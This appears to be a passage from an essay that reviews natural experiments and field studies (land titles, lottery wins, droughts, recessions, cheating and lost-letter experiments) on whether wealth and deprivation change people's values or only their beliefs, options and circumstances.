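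This makes the fox a doubtful example of changed values. Read literally, the fable describes a change of belief, since the fox decides that these grapes are sour but may like sweet grapes as much as ever. If his desire for the grapes returns as soon as they come within reach, it is state-dependent, even if it was absent for years.

The economist Amartya Sen thought that something similar happens to people in lasting deprivation. A landless labourer or an oppressed wife may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop longing for what seems impossible. Sen argued that a measure of welfare based on satisfied desires would then count such people as doing well. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum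 wrote about women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no clean water, but did not think of their conditions as unhealthy. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand better.

Neither example shows that people had stopped wanting health. The widows may have compared themselves with other widows, and the women in Andhra Pradesh may not have known that anything better was possible. In a reply to Sen, the economist Bina Agarwal argued that women who seem to accept their position often see their interests clearly but have no safe way to pursue them. For example, a wife may obey her husband in public but secretly hide money from him. On this view, deprived people still value the same things but expect less or keep quiet about what they want.

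Asking people whether they are satisfied cannot show whether deprivation has changed what they want, because a satisfied answer may reflect either a small want or a low expectation. Suppose a woman who has always eaten one meal a day says she is content. If she takes a second meal as soon as it is free, safe and certain to continue, she wanted it all along. If she turns it down, knowing what it would do for her health and having nothing to fear from accepting, her want may really have shrunk. Deprivation seems more likely to shrink wants for things people have never had, such as education or a say in family decisions, than the want for food, because people who lack food keep feeling hungry.

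### Malleable values and deeper ones

In *Premise one*, part of a series on AI and value change, Ammann (2023) argues more generally that human values are malleable. She distinguishes replacing a value, adding one and refining one. For example, someone who thought honesty meant not telling lies refines that value when they come to think it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Ammann counts any of these changes as genuine only if it could have gone another way, because otherwise the person might just be working out a value they already had.

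Ammann points out that if values were fixed, children would already have all the values they will hold as adults. One could reply that children do have these values in latent form. She answers with the example of a child who hates violence, and who might grow up to be a pacifist or to believe that only a powerful state can keep the peace. But these two adults could hate violence equally and disagree only about what reduces it, which weakens the example.

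Her main argument is better. People have limited minds and sometimes meet situations they have never imagined, so they cannot already have an attitude to everything. Reliable contraception, for instance, raised questions about sex, marriage and the position of women that few people had needed to answer before. When someone's existing values leave a question open and they could settle it either way, they acquire a new value by settling it. Not every new case requires this, since someone who hates cruelty needs no new value to object to a new instrument of torture. This is a good argument that values can change, but it does not establish that poverty or wealth changes them, or in which direction.

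The main objection is that one can always redescribe a change of values as a deeper, fixed value meeting new conditions. Ammann gives the example of someone who wants a yellow box because she likes chocolates and believes it contains some. When she learns that the box is empty, she stops wanting it, but she still likes chocolates just as much. Perhaps a man who comes to love poetry has likewise only found a new way to get the pleasure he always wanted. Ammann replies that this explanation is too easy, since one can always invent a deeper value, and that one cannot predict from a general desire for pleasure whether the man will take up jazz.

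Suppose that before a famine a person counts a stranger's gain as half as important as her own, and afterwards as only a fifth as important. We could say that her values changed, or that she always had the same function U(x, k), which measures how much she favours outcome x given k, everything that has happened to her so far. On the second description, U gives strangers a weight of a half before a famine and a fifth after it. This fits all her choices, but it would have fitted any other weights equally well, so nobody could have used it to predict these weights. It also doesn't help predict whether she will go back to a half when the harvests recover.

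Some redescriptions do make predictions, because the deeper value is definite enough that the person's later behaviour could prove the explanation wrong. If the woman wants the yellow box only for its chocolates, and someone moves them to a red box, she should lose interest in the yellow box and want the red one. If the man reads poetry only to please a friend, he should stop when the friend moves away.

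Kohn's surveys offer a more realistic test. Men who took orders at work tended to value obedience in their children. Perhaps they wanted their children to do well, as other fathers did, and expected them to have jobs like their own. If so, such a father should value independence in a daughter who is sure to become a surgeon, and his job should not affect how he likes to spend his weekends. But men who used their own judgement at work also valued self-direction in their free time, which counts against this explanation. Another possibility is that these men had become good at making decisions and enjoyed using the skill. Researchers could test this by teaching the skill to men whose jobs stay the same. Saying only that the men had a deep and permanent preference for living the way they work would restate Kohn's finding without explaining it.

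## Windfalls and hard times as natural experiments

American men in the poorest tenth of the population are 60 times as likely to receive a prison sentence within five years as men in the richest tenth. In Sweden, which has low inequality and a generous welfare state, the poorest men are still 20 times as likely as the richest. In *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025) give both figures and ask how much of the gap comes from money itself.

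Poverty might cause none of the difference in crime between rich and poor. As Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Poor People Commit More Crime?* (2023) explains, conscientious people may both earn more and break fewer laws. In a hypothetical town, careful people are rich and 1 per cent of them commit a crime each year, while careless people are poor and 10 per cent do. The poor are ten times as likely to offend, but if every careless person were given a fortune, 10 per cent of them might still offend.

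Kohn's team had a similar difficulty, because independent-minded men may choose independent jobs. A lottery avoids this problem. If luck alone decides who gets the money, winners and losers should have been equally careful and law-abiding beforehand, on average, so a clear difference between them afterwards must come from the money. Bad luck such as a drought is useful in the same way, because it ruins careful and careless farmers alike. Researchers call it a natural experiment when events divide people like this without anyone planning a study.

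When people gain or lose money by luck, researchers can show that the money caused a change, but not whether the change was in options, beliefs, present state or values. They still need the three tests (identical options, carry-over and persistence) to distinguish these.

### Land titles and beliefs about the world

In 1981 about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland on the edge of Buenos Aires. The land consisted of thirteen tracts with different private owners, though the families thought it belonged to the state. In 1984 the provincial congress passed a law to expropriate the owners and give the land to the squatters. Eight owners accepted compensation, and the squatters on their tracts received legal titles between 1989 and 1991. The other five went to court. One settled, and the squatters on that tract received titles in 1997 and 1998, but the other four cases were still unresolved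 in 2004. Whether neighbours who had arrived at the same time became owners therefore depended on a decision by someone they had never heard of.

*Property Rights and Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky 2004) uses an early 2003 survey of 313 households that had arrived before the owners made their decisions. Households with and without a title offer were very similar at the start, although those without one had slightly larger plots. Some families never received the titles the state offered them, often because they had not completed the paperwork. To keep such differences between families from distorting the results, the researchers estimated the effect of a title using only the variation that came from the owners' decisions.

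They asked four questions about how the world works, and put the same questions to the general population of Buenos Aires.

| Belief | Squatters without titles | Squatters with titles | Buenos Aires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can succeed without a large group | 32% | 44% | 44% |
| Money is important for happiness | 49% | 67% | 67% |
| People who make an effort end up better off | 74% | 79% | 73% |
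| Other people can be trusted | 30% | 41% | 48% |

The difference on effort could easily be due to chance, and the evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on the first two beliefs. Taken together, though, the new owners' answers were much closer to those of the city as a whole. In the published version, *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007), titles raised an index of market-friendly beliefs by 20 per cent.

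Di Tella and colleagues also asked four questions about how things ought to be. Is it fair to pay a fast bricklayer more than a slower one with a larger family? Should the government tax the rich and give the money to the poor? How much should it help flood victims at the expense of schools? Is it right for a family to occupy land that its owner is not using? Land titles made no detectable difference to any of the answers, even though the last question described what all these families had done.

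The evidence for this null result is stronger when the answers are combined. On any single question, the study could have missed a shift of 12 percentage points, about the size of the shift in trust. The researchers therefore also added up each person's answers into two scores from 0 to 4, one for beliefs and one for values. Titles raised the belief score by 0.53 and changed the values score by −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.28 either way. If titles changed these values at all, they very probably changed them much less than they changed beliefs.

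The new beliefs pass two of the tests. Everyone answered the same questions without having to give anything up, so a difference in options cannot easily explain the answers, and the effect carried over from land to matters such as trust. Nobody took the titles away, so the study could not check whether the beliefs would persist without them. Families who had held titles for more than a decade did not differ detectably from those who had held them for about five years. The beliefs also did not seem to come only from a higher standard of living. *Property Rights for the Poor* reports that families with titles had invested more in their houses and in their children's education, but the effect on beliefs remained when Di Tella and colleagues took account of income, schooling and the size of the house.

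The question about money and happiness asks for a fact, but a person who says that money does not matter for happiness may also mean that she does not much want it. Di Tella and colleagues suggest that families without titles had more to gain from playing down money, because this made their bad luck hurt less. If so, they resemble Elster's fox, and receiving titles restored the new owners' interest in money. A similar explanation may apply to the question about success. The new owners were more likely than their neighbours to think that a person can succeed alone, even though they owed their land to a collective occupation. The neighbours still had a shared struggle ahead and may have found it useful to believe in groups.

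### Money, crime and politics

A property title gives a family security and legal standing as well as wealth. A lottery prize is closer to money alone, so it is better for studying whether wealth itself keeps people from breaking the law.

Cesarini and colleagues matched more than 280,000 players in four Swedish lotteries to the national register of convictions. They compared people with the same chances of winning, such as subscribers who held the same number of tickets in the same draw, so that only luck determined who won more. They published their analysis plan before linking the lottery data to the criminal records, so they could not pick whichever comparison gave a striking result.

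For each $100,000 won, the share of players convicted of a crime within seven years rose by 0.19 percentage points, from an average of 3.8 per cent. That rise could easily be chance, but the data rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a fall of more than 0.11 points. In the Swedish population, people with 10 per cent more income have a conviction rate 0.3 to 0.4 points lower. When Cesarini and colleagues converted the prizes into a yearly income, a 10 per cent increase lowered the conviction rate by at most 0.08 points. Most of the difference in crime between richer and poorer Swedes must therefore come from something other than the money they have as adults.

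A study of American tax records found a similar result. The researchers could not see how many tickets people had bought, so they measured the difference in imprisonment between large and small winners and subtracted the same difference among people who would not win until eight years later. Among 1.2 million winners, an extra $100,000 increased the risk of prison by an estimated 0.04 percentage points, from an average of about 1.2 per cent, but this increase could again be due to chance. The data rule out a fall of more than 0.07 points.

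The results on violence matter most for attitudes to harm, but they are less precise. The estimated effect on violent crime in Sweden was close to zero, with a margin of error that included a fall of a fifth. Traffic offences are by far the most common crimes in the Swedish data, and someone may drive too fast without being indifferent to other people. Leaving out these offences did not change the overall conclusion.

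The lotteries provide little support for the idea that having less money makes adults more willing to break the law, but they do not rule out that poverty affects values. If a poor childhood had made someone less honest, a prize at 50 might come too late to reverse it. The prize also leaves the winner with the same friends and habits.

They also create some difficulty for explanations based on fixed values. If people steal because they are near a desperation threshold, a large prize should stop them. But convictions did not fall even among the poorest tenth of players in either country, and in Sweden they may have risen. Perhaps few of these players were close to disaster, or perhaps desperation depends on cash in hand rather than lifetime wealth. Cesarini and colleagues cite several studies in which crimes committed for money rose late in the period between benefit payments, when people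 had least to spend. An effect that comes and goes with each payment fits a change in options or present state much better than a change in values.

Some earlier studies found that cash support reduced crime, but Cesarini and colleagues point out that the support often came with conditions, such as staying out of trouble. Those conditions would give people a reason to obey the law even if the money itself had no effect.

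A windfall can change people's political views, but mostly on matters that affect their own money. *The Causal Effects of Wealth on Political Participation and Political Preferences* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2023) found that Swedes who won large prizes were no more likely than others to vote or run for office, but became more hostile to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. Winners answered the same questions as everyone else but faced different options, because these taxes would now cost them more. Brännlund and colleagues thought the pattern was consistent with material self-interest.

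David Broockman, Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied a windfall that went only to people with low incomes. In their trial of 3,000 Americans, a non-profit organisation gave $1,000 a month, tax-free, to 1,000 randomly chosen participants for three years, and $50 a month to the other 2,000 for comparison. In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, they report that the larger payments had no effect on political participation or engagement. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but the trial rules out an effect of $12,000 a year on voting as large as this pattern would suggest.

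Political preferences also stayed largely the same. Americans with higher incomes tend to be more conservative about economic policy, but the payments again had less effect than one would predict by comparing richer and poorer people. This is evidence against the view that a moderate rise in income soon gives people the politics of the better-off. However, the recipients knew the money would stop after three years. Someone who expects to be poor again has good reason to keep supporting help for the poor, so the trial is a weaker test of what permanent security would do.

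A windfall can also change how much people work without changing how much they value work. Swedish lottery winners cut their work modestly, and the reduction lasted, whether they received a lump sum or monthly instalments. The falling marginal utility of money would predict this even if their values had not changed. To find out whether winners value work itself less, a researcher would need to ask them something that does not depend on their need for pay, such as how much they would mind having nothing useful to do.

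### Hunger, war and the treatment of other people

Losing the means to survive might affect people more than gaining a prize. In rural Tanzania, villagers sometimes kill people they accuse of witchcraft, typically elderly women killed by their relatives. *Poverty and Witch Killing* (Miguel, 2005) uses variation in rainfall to test whether sudden poverty leads to these murders. Villagers cannot control the rain, and in this region both drought and flood lead to poor harvests and near-famine.

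Miguel's data covered 67 villages over 11 years. There were twice as many witch murders in years of extreme rainfall as in other years, according to Atlas Obscura's *Changes in Climate Have Always Made Things Worse for (Accused) Witches*. The timing of the murders within the year also suggests a link to food. UC Berkeley's *Study links extreme weather, poverty and witch killings* (2003) reports that they were twice as common in the hungry season, from February to July. Other murders did not increase during drought or flooding.

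If hunger had made villagers care less about human life in general, they would probably have killed more people of other kinds too. The result fails the carry-over test. It also seems to fail the persistence test, because the killings were concentrated in the bad years. But that evidence is about villages, and a man who has killed his aunt may have changed for good even if his village is peaceful the following year.

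Two explanations fit the pattern well without any change in values. When a household doesn't have enough food, sparing an elderly relative means the others go hungrier. Or her relatives may believe that she caused the drought and that killing her will protect the family. The second explanation requires a belief in witchcraft, which presumably exists in good years too, and a new suspicion of a particular woman. In either case, local custom helps determine who is killed, since hunger alone does not explain why families accuse old women of magic.

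War seems to have a different effect. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) reviewed and reanalysed evidence from nearly 20 studies, using surveys and behavioural experiments from more than 40 countries. People exposed to war violence tended to cooperate more with others in their area afterwards, take a greater part in community life and behave more generously.

War is a less clean natural experiment than rainfall. Soldiers may attack a village because its people are well organised, and the least cooperative villagers may be the first to leave. Either would make the people who remain look unusually cooperative even if the war had changed nobody. A convincing study has to compare people who had about the same chance of becoming victims, such as neighbours when a shell happened to hit one house and not the other.

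If experiencing wartime violence does make people more cooperative, that is closer to a change in values than anything in the windfall studies. Researchers can offer the same choices to people with and without that experience, and a game about sharing money is quite unlike a war. The extra cooperation also appears to outlast the violence, since Bauer and colleagues describe it as a positive legacy of war.

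Beliefs could still explain part of it. Someone whose neighbours hid her from soldiers has learned that they are reliable. That gives her a good reason to join a village committee with them, but much less reason to share money with an anonymous villager who can never repay her.

Bauer and colleagues also found some indication that violence especially strengthens norms and preferences favouring a person's own group. A survivor may become kinder to her neighbours but not to strangers, and if she is hostile to the other side, stronger loyalty to her own could make another war more likely. A study that measured only how people treat their neighbours might find survivors more cooperative, but it could not show whether they cared more about people in general or had only become more loyal to their group.

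### Recessions in youth

Many psychologists think people are easiest to change when they are young. The impressionable-years hypothesis is that core attitudes and values form in early adulthood, roughly between 18 and 25, and then change little. The increasing-persistence hypothesis is that people gradually become less open to change throughout life, while the lifelong-openness hypothesis is that they remain open to it at every age.

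Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2009), in *Growing Up in a Recession*, tested whether a bad economy between the ages of 18 and 25 has a lasting effect on political views. People born in the same year share many experiences besides a recession, such as new technology and changes in schooling. Because recessions hit some regions harder than others, Giuliano and Spilimbergo could isolate their effect by comparing people according to economic conditions in the region where they had lived as adolescents. They used American survey data from 1972 to 2010 and controlled for age, generation, survey year and many features of a person's background.

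People who had lived through a recession in those years were more likely to want the government to help the poor, to think that success depends on luck, and to vote for left-wing parties. The effects lasted well beyond youth and were slightly stronger among poorer and less educated people. Giuliano and Spilimbergo calculated that, in some regions and years, these experiences could account for up to 15 per cent of the probability of voting for a Democratic presidential candidate. They found similar results in a survey of 37 countries and in a study that followed Americans who finished high school in 1972.

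Bietenbeck and Thiemann, in *Revisiting the effect of growing up in a recession*, repeated the original analysis, then added more recent surveys and tried another international dataset. They reproduced the results on support for redistribution but found the results on other outcomes less clear-cut. This difference matters for telling whether recessions change values or beliefs. One obvious explanation is that a recession teaches young people that effort often goes unrewarded, which leads them to support redistribution. If so, the effect on belief in luck should be at least as robust as the effect on support for redistribution.

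The result is good evidence of persistence, although circumstances may not have returned to normal for everyone. People who look for their first job in a recession can earn less for years, and those who still do have more to gain from redistribution. The result is weaker evidence of carry-over, because opinions about poverty are fairly closely related to the experience of a bad job market, and none of the three survey questions covered how people treat strangers or whether they would harm someone for money.

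Ordinary learning could explain even the special influence of experiences in youth. Suppose people judge the risk of a bad year by the share of bad years they have seen since they were 16. A two-year recession hits a man of 20 who has seen four good years and a man of 60 who has seen 44. Afterwards the young man puts the risk at 2 in 6, or 33 per cent, and the old man at 2 in 46, or about 4 per cent. Both form beliefs by the same rule and may have the same values, but the recession changes the young man's estimate far more because it makes up more of his experience.

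In this example, the effect should also fade predictably. After twenty more good years, the younger man would put the risk of a recession at 2 in 26, or about 8 per cent. If his support for redistribution faded at the same rate, his belief about the risk would be enough to explain it. If his support stayed as strong as ever, a change in values would be more likely.

A later review, *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2024), concluded that shocks in young adulthood have stronger and longer-lasting effects than shocks at other ages, but acknowledged that most surveys cannot distinguish a change in preferences from a change in beliefs. The direction of the effect is less settled than its timing. Giuliano and Spilimbergo's earlier study found that recessions moved young people to the left, but according to the review, bad economic shocks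 generally move preferences and beliefs to the right. Knowing that a generation grew up in hard times is therefore not enough to predict what it will want.

### Adult windfalls compared with hardship in youth

Three years of extra money hardly changed the politics of low-income Americans, while a recession at 20 can still affect a person's politics in middle age. This may be because circumstances form values only in youth, but the two kinds of study also differ in ways other than their subjects' age, and those may matter as much.

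Lottery studies can also test whether money has more effect in childhood, because some winners have children. Cesarini and colleagues followed children who were under 18 when a parent won. In Sweden, each $100,000 raised a child's risk of conviction over about ten years by 0.06 percentage points, from an average of 11.9 per cent, but this estimate is imprecise and is consistent with a fall of up to 0.92 points. The American estimate is much more precise. Children's risk of prison rose by 0.02 points, from an average of 1.3 per cent, and the data rule out a fall of more than 0.06 points. The children of large Swedish winners were also no more likely to vote. Extra money during childhood seems to have had as little effect on these outcomes as extra money later on.

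However, Cesarini and colleagues cite a study by Randall Akee and others in which payments from casino profits reduced minor crime among young people. They note that the casino may also have given the parents better jobs, so the payments were perhaps not the only cause. When they combined their own estimates with those of Akee's team and a Danish study of refugees, they found that 10 per cent more parental income reduced children's crime by only about 0.4 per cent.

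Adults can change too. The heads of household in Buenos Aires, some of whom were well past 25 when they received titles, reported different beliefs afterward. At least for beliefs, this fits better with people staying open to change throughout life than with their views setting in early adulthood. Among Swedish lottery players, however, the effect of a prize on crime was about the same above and below the age of 50, and too small to detect in either group.

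Another difference is that a lottery prize changes one household's circumstances, while a recession affects a whole community. A lottery winner learns nothing about how the economy treats hard-working people, and everyone around her stays as they were. In a recession, a young person's friends lose their jobs as well, and her teachers, employers and politicians start to talk and act differently. In Bisin and Verdier's model, children pick up many of their values from adults other than their parents, so a change that affects a whole community could influence the next generation even if the same change in one household would not. Because lottery studies look at one person becoming richer in a society that is otherwise the same, they cannot show what happens when the whole society becomes richer, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart tried to find out by comparing generations.

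The studies also measured different outcomes, which may explain part of the contrast between adults and the young. For adults the outcome was criminal convictions, which are rare and extreme, while for the young it was political opinions, which can shift slightly on a five-point scale. A prize might make many winners a little kinder without preventing a single crime. Similarly, young people who live through a recession might favour redistribution more without becoming kinder to the people around them.

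A fairer comparison would give the same lasting income to some people aged 20 and others aged 50, chosen by lot from the same towns. Ten years later, researchers would ask the recipients, and similar people who had received nothing, to divide money between two strangers and to say how dangerous and how fair they thought the world was. There would be good evidence that wealth forms values in youth if the younger recipients divided the money differently from their untreated peers, the older recipients did not, and beliefs about the world did not explain the difference. Researchers would need a natural experiment to learn whether hardship does the same, since they could not ethically make people poor.

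## Experiments on scarcity, cheating and harm to others

Researchers can also study people who are already poor because of bad land, a lean season or an economic slump, and offer them the same choices as everyone else. These choices are usually small and private, such as whether to destroy a stranger's money, lie about a coin toss or forward a misdelivered letter.

### Paying to harm a neighbour

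Herders in southern Namibia share their grazing land, and for geological reasons some areas grow much less fodder than others. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014), in *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior*, compared herders from a high-yield and a low-yield area. They used a joy-of-destruction game, which pairs people anonymously and lets each pay to destroy some of the other's money without gaining any. Herders from the low-yield area destroyed their partner's money twice as often.

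A greater need for money cannot explain the difference. Money is worth more to a poor herder, so a poor herder with the same values as a richer one should be less willing to spend it on hurting someone. Poverty caused by geology also allows a fairer comparison than most poverty does, because the herders' characters did not determine how much grass grew. But families may have moved between the areas, and the areas may differ in other ways.

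Years of competition for grass may have made the herders more spiteful, or may only have changed what they expect of each other. A herder who has learned that neighbours take whatever they can may expect his partner to destroy his money, and so destroy some of his partner's to stay level, even if he minds being the poorer of the two no more than other herders would. An earlier working paper, *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), reports that scarcity made no detectable difference to how much the herders cooperated in a game where everyone gains if all contribute to a common fund. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when they have a lot to gain, but turn spiteful when they have nothing to gain and might fall behind. Letting herders destroy the money of someone who could not destroy theirs would help to separate spite from the fear of being harmed.

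The witch killings in Tanzania became less common when rainfall was normal. But the low-yield land in Namibia is always poor, so nobody knows whether the herders there would become less spiteful on better land.

### Cheating before the harvest and during a slump

Farmers in a remote village at the foot of Guatemala's Fuego volcano depend on coffee, so they earn money during the five-month harvest and very little in the other seven months. Aksoy and Palma (2019), in *The effects of scarcity on cheating and in-group favoritism*, gave 109 of them the chance to cheat for money, without consequences, in both periods. The farmers cheated about as much in the lean months as during the harvest.

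In his own account of the experiment, *It's Not for the Money. Scammers Cheat Because They're Cheaters* (Word&Way), Marco Palma concludes that people inclined to cheat will do so whether they are rich or poor. AgriLife Today's *Cheater, cheater* (2019) goes further and calls cheating an innate trait. The experiment cannot show that cheating is innate, because these villagers live through the same cycle every year, and a lifetime of insecurity could have shaped their honesty and left it the same in both seasons. A test of 109 people could also miss a moderate change, although a study of 568 farmers in Thailand found much the same result.

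A sudden and much deeper loss of income had a very different effect in Kenya. *Hitting Rock Bottom* (Alfonsi, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) used a long-running survey that had randomly split its participants into two halves. Interviewers happened to finish with the first half in February 2020, just before the Covid-19 crisis, and questioned the second half between October 2020 and October 2021. Median earnings per person had by then fallen by 51 per cent. The participants, who were about 34 on average, reported no worse health than before, so any change in their behaviour is more likely to have come from lost income than from illness.

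Each of the 5,664 participants silently picked heads or tails, looked at five coins on a screen, and only then told the interviewer which side they had picked. They earned 40 shillings for every coin showing that side, so they could win up to 200 shillings, about one and a half times the average daily earnings per person. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but if everyone was honest, about half of the participants would have named the side that paid more. If a share x of people lie whenever it pays, the share naming the better side is 0.5 + 0.5x. That share was 71.6 per cent before the crisis and 86.1 per cent during it, which implies that 43 per cent of people were willing to lie before the crisis and 72 per cent during it.

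| Gain from lying | Estimated liars before the crisis | Estimated liars during the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 40 shillings | 29% | 55% |
| 120 shillings | 45% | 75% |
| 200 shillings | 56% | 86% |

Alfonsi and colleagues ask whether hardship undermines people's preference for honesty, but their own model explains the result while keeping that preference fixed. In the model, a person with income Y lies to gain B when

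U(Y + B) − U(Y) ≥ C(τ, L)

U is the utility of money and C is the psychological disutility of lying. C rises with τ, how strongly she prefers to tell the truth, and falls with L, the share of other people she thinks are cheating. As in the helping rule, the same sum is worth more to someone poorer, so a person who is honest at her usual income may lie once it halves, even if C stays the same.

The timing suggests that L changed too. Cheating kept rising during the crisis and passed 90 per cent by the end, whereas a single drop in income should have produced a single jump in cheating. People may have gradually learned that others were cheating, or used up their savings. Alfonsi and colleagues did not measure beliefs, and their survey ended during the crisis, so it cannot show whether people became honest again once they recovered.

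People's present state also seems to have mattered. Some participants answered questions about their savings and debts just before the game. This made no difference before the crisis, but during the crisis they cheated more than other participants. A lasting change in values would not depend on which questions someone had answered a few minutes earlier.

Alfonsi and colleagues think the lean season has less effect than the slump because people can foresee it and prepare. In line with this, the Kenyan farmers in their sample did not cheat more at particular times of year. Elbaek, Mitkidis and colleagues (2021), in *Material Scarcity and Unethical Economic Behavior*, combined 44 studies with 6,921 participants and found that acute scarcity may make people behave less ethically, but that chronic scarcity (such as that of people from lower social classes) does not. This is not what one would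 expect if years of poverty wore down people's honesty. However, poorer Kenyans cheated somewhat more than richer ones even before the crisis.

### Whether the rich behave worse

In 2012 the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues reported that upper-class people lied and cheated more than others, viewed greed more favorably, and were more likely to break traffic laws. In several of their studies, upper-class people chose the selfish option twice as often. Psychologists suggested that wealth reduces empathy and that poverty increases it.

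Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017), in *Are the rich more selfish than the poor*, point out that a traffic fine hurts a rich driver less, so he may speed more even if he cares just as much about other people. They also report that critics faulted this early research for using small samples, mostly of students. Two later attempts to replicate the 2012 findings failed.

Larger studies have found different results. Stefan Trautmann and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Dutch people and found that the wealthy reported more tax evasion and adultery, but also more volunteering and more trust in others. Wealth was unrelated to lying, stealing or taking bribes. Martin Korndörfer and colleagues, using mostly German and American surveys, found that people of higher social class gave, volunteered and helped more. These studies rely on self-reports, and people who cheat on their taxes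 may also lie about it in surveys.

*Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes two opposing theories. Poorer people may help more because they face more risks and depend more on one another, or richer people may help more because they can afford to. The meta-analysis it reports, by Wu and colleagues, covered 471 studies and over 2.3 million participants. It found a correlation of 0.065 between social class and helpfulness, so class accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in how much people help.

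That average combines different kinds of help, and the correlation varies between them. *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke) reanalysed 245 of the studies. The correlation was 0.12 when helping cost money and the helper had no direct contact with the recipient, as with most donations to charity. It was only about 0.02 when the two had direct contact, whether or not helping cost money.

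Stark and colleagues also gave 958 people either $0.50 or $2 to share with a partner. Those with $2 gave more on average ($0.68 against $0.20) but a smaller share of what they had (34 per cent against 40 per cent), so which group looks more generous depends on the measure. The amounts had been assigned by chance only minutes earlier, so the difference reflects the options people had rather than values formed by wealth.

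### Separating concern for others from need for money

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether rich and poor people care equally about others. Between October and December 2013, researchers in postal uniforms put envelopes through the doors of 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. The rich households had an average wealth of about €2.5 million and the poor households about €27,000. Each envelope was addressed to a man named Joost, as if misdelivered, and was transparent enough to show a card from his grandfather with a gift of €5 or €20. To send it on, the household only had to drop it in a public mailbox.

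Half of the envelopes contained a banknote, and the other half contained a bank transfer card that only Joost could use. People who kept a banknote gained money, while those who kept a card only saved the time it would have taken to post it.

| Contents | Rich households that returned it | Poor households that returned it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Banknote | 77% | 28% |

The amount made no clear difference. The banknotes reduced returns by 20 percentage points among the poor and by 9 among the rich. This fits the idea that the poor needed the money more, but the sample was too small to establish that the two reductions differed. Need for the money also does not explain why the poor returned far fewer transfer cards as well.

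Andreoni and colleagues thought financial stress might explain it. Poor households returned most transfer cards in the week they were due to receive their benefits or wages, and fewer in each week after that. Rich households showed no such decline. In the 2017 paper's model, a household returns a transfer card when

α − p(w + 1) > 0

and a banknote when

α − n − q(w + 1) > 0

Here α is concern for others, w is the number of weeks since payday, p is the weekly effect of financial pressure on returning cards, q is the same effect for banknotes, and n is the net benefit of keeping cash. One can estimate α and p from the transfer cards, because n does not affect whether people return them, and then estimate n and q from the banknotes.

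The model's estimate of α was 0.776 for the rich and 0.850 for the poor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its estimate of n was close to zero for the rich and 1.461 for the poor. Andreoni and colleagues concluded that rich and poor care equally about others and that the main difference between them "is simply that the rich have more money". If they are right, the helping rule implies that poor households were giving up more utility than rich ones for a stranger both cared about equally.

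The evidence for equal concern is much weaker than the evidence for unequal behaviour. The difference in α is −0.075 with a standard error of 0.38, so the data are consistent with a large difference in either direction. The result also depends on an assumption about payday, and converting the estimates back into return rates shows how much.

| Transfer cards | Poor | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks after payday | 17% | 91% |
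| Week of payday | 66% | 82% |
| With all financial pressure removed | 80% | 78% |

The first two rows describe weeks in which the researchers delivered envelopes, while the last is an extrapolation. It assumes that payday relieves only part of the financial pressure on poor households, and that removing the rest would raise returns by as much as being one week closer to payday does. This is plausible because poor people still have worries on payday, and Andreoni and colleagues argue that the extrapolation may even understate how much the poor care. But if payday removed all the pressure, the remaining gap of 16 points would be evidence that the poor cared less. NYU Abu Dhabi, where Nikos Nikiforakis works, announced that poor households returned about as many envelopes as rich ones just after payday. That is at best roughly true of envelopes containing transfer cards. By the same estimates,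 poor households returned only 27 per cent of envelopes containing banknotes that week, while rich households returned 81 per cent.

The value of n is also ambiguous because it combines the usefulness of the money with any guilt about keeping it, so a high n could mean that the poor needed the cash more or that they felt less guilty. Andreoni and colleagues preferred the first explanation because they had already found α to be similar in rich and poor.

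The published version, *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (2021), makes a more modest claim. It omits the model of equal concern from its main text and reports that rich households were still 31 points more likely to return transfer cards after adjusting for payday and distance to the mailbox. Andreoni and colleagues say they cannot identify the reason from their data, but it might be wealth, education or social status.

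Further tests ruled out some other explanations. The researchers posted 85 envelopes to Joost themselves, and 84 arrived intact. In a survey of 45 social-housing tenants, 89 per cent knew how to return misdelivered post. Poor households might have been reluctant to help someone better off, so the researchers sent 45 of them a card in which the grandfather wrote that Joost was struggling to pay his bills. The households returned 53 per cent of these cards, not clearly more than before.

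In another test, households could earn €20 by posting an envelope to a university. Sixty per cent of poor households did so, compared with 69 per cent of rich ones. Since many poor households didn't post an envelope even when they would be paid for it, their failure to post Joost's card is weak evidence that they didn't care about him. Rich households posted Joost's envelope more often than the one that earned them €20, perhaps because €20 meant little to them.

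### Why scarcity can increase or reduce helping

In *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024) propose that scarcity affects people in two steps. First it draws their attention to what they lack and fills their minds with worry. They then rely more on habits, emotions and what others expect of them. Whether this makes them kinder depends partly on whether kindness would help them get what they lack. During a Covid-19 lockdown, for example, people who mainly missed their freedom cooperated less in an economic game and were less willing to give up time outdoors to shorten the lockdown for everyone. People who mainly missed company cooperated more and were more willing to give up that time.

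The same reasoning might explain why findings on scarcity and loyalty to one's group differ. People who feel short of money tend to prefer local charities to international ones, but Thai rice farmers and the Guatemalan coffee farmers favoured their own group more after the harvest began, when they had more to spare. Civai and colleagues suggest that everyone in these farming communities faces the same shortages, so people who share with outsiders in a bad month can expect help in return, whereas donors to a distant charity cannot.

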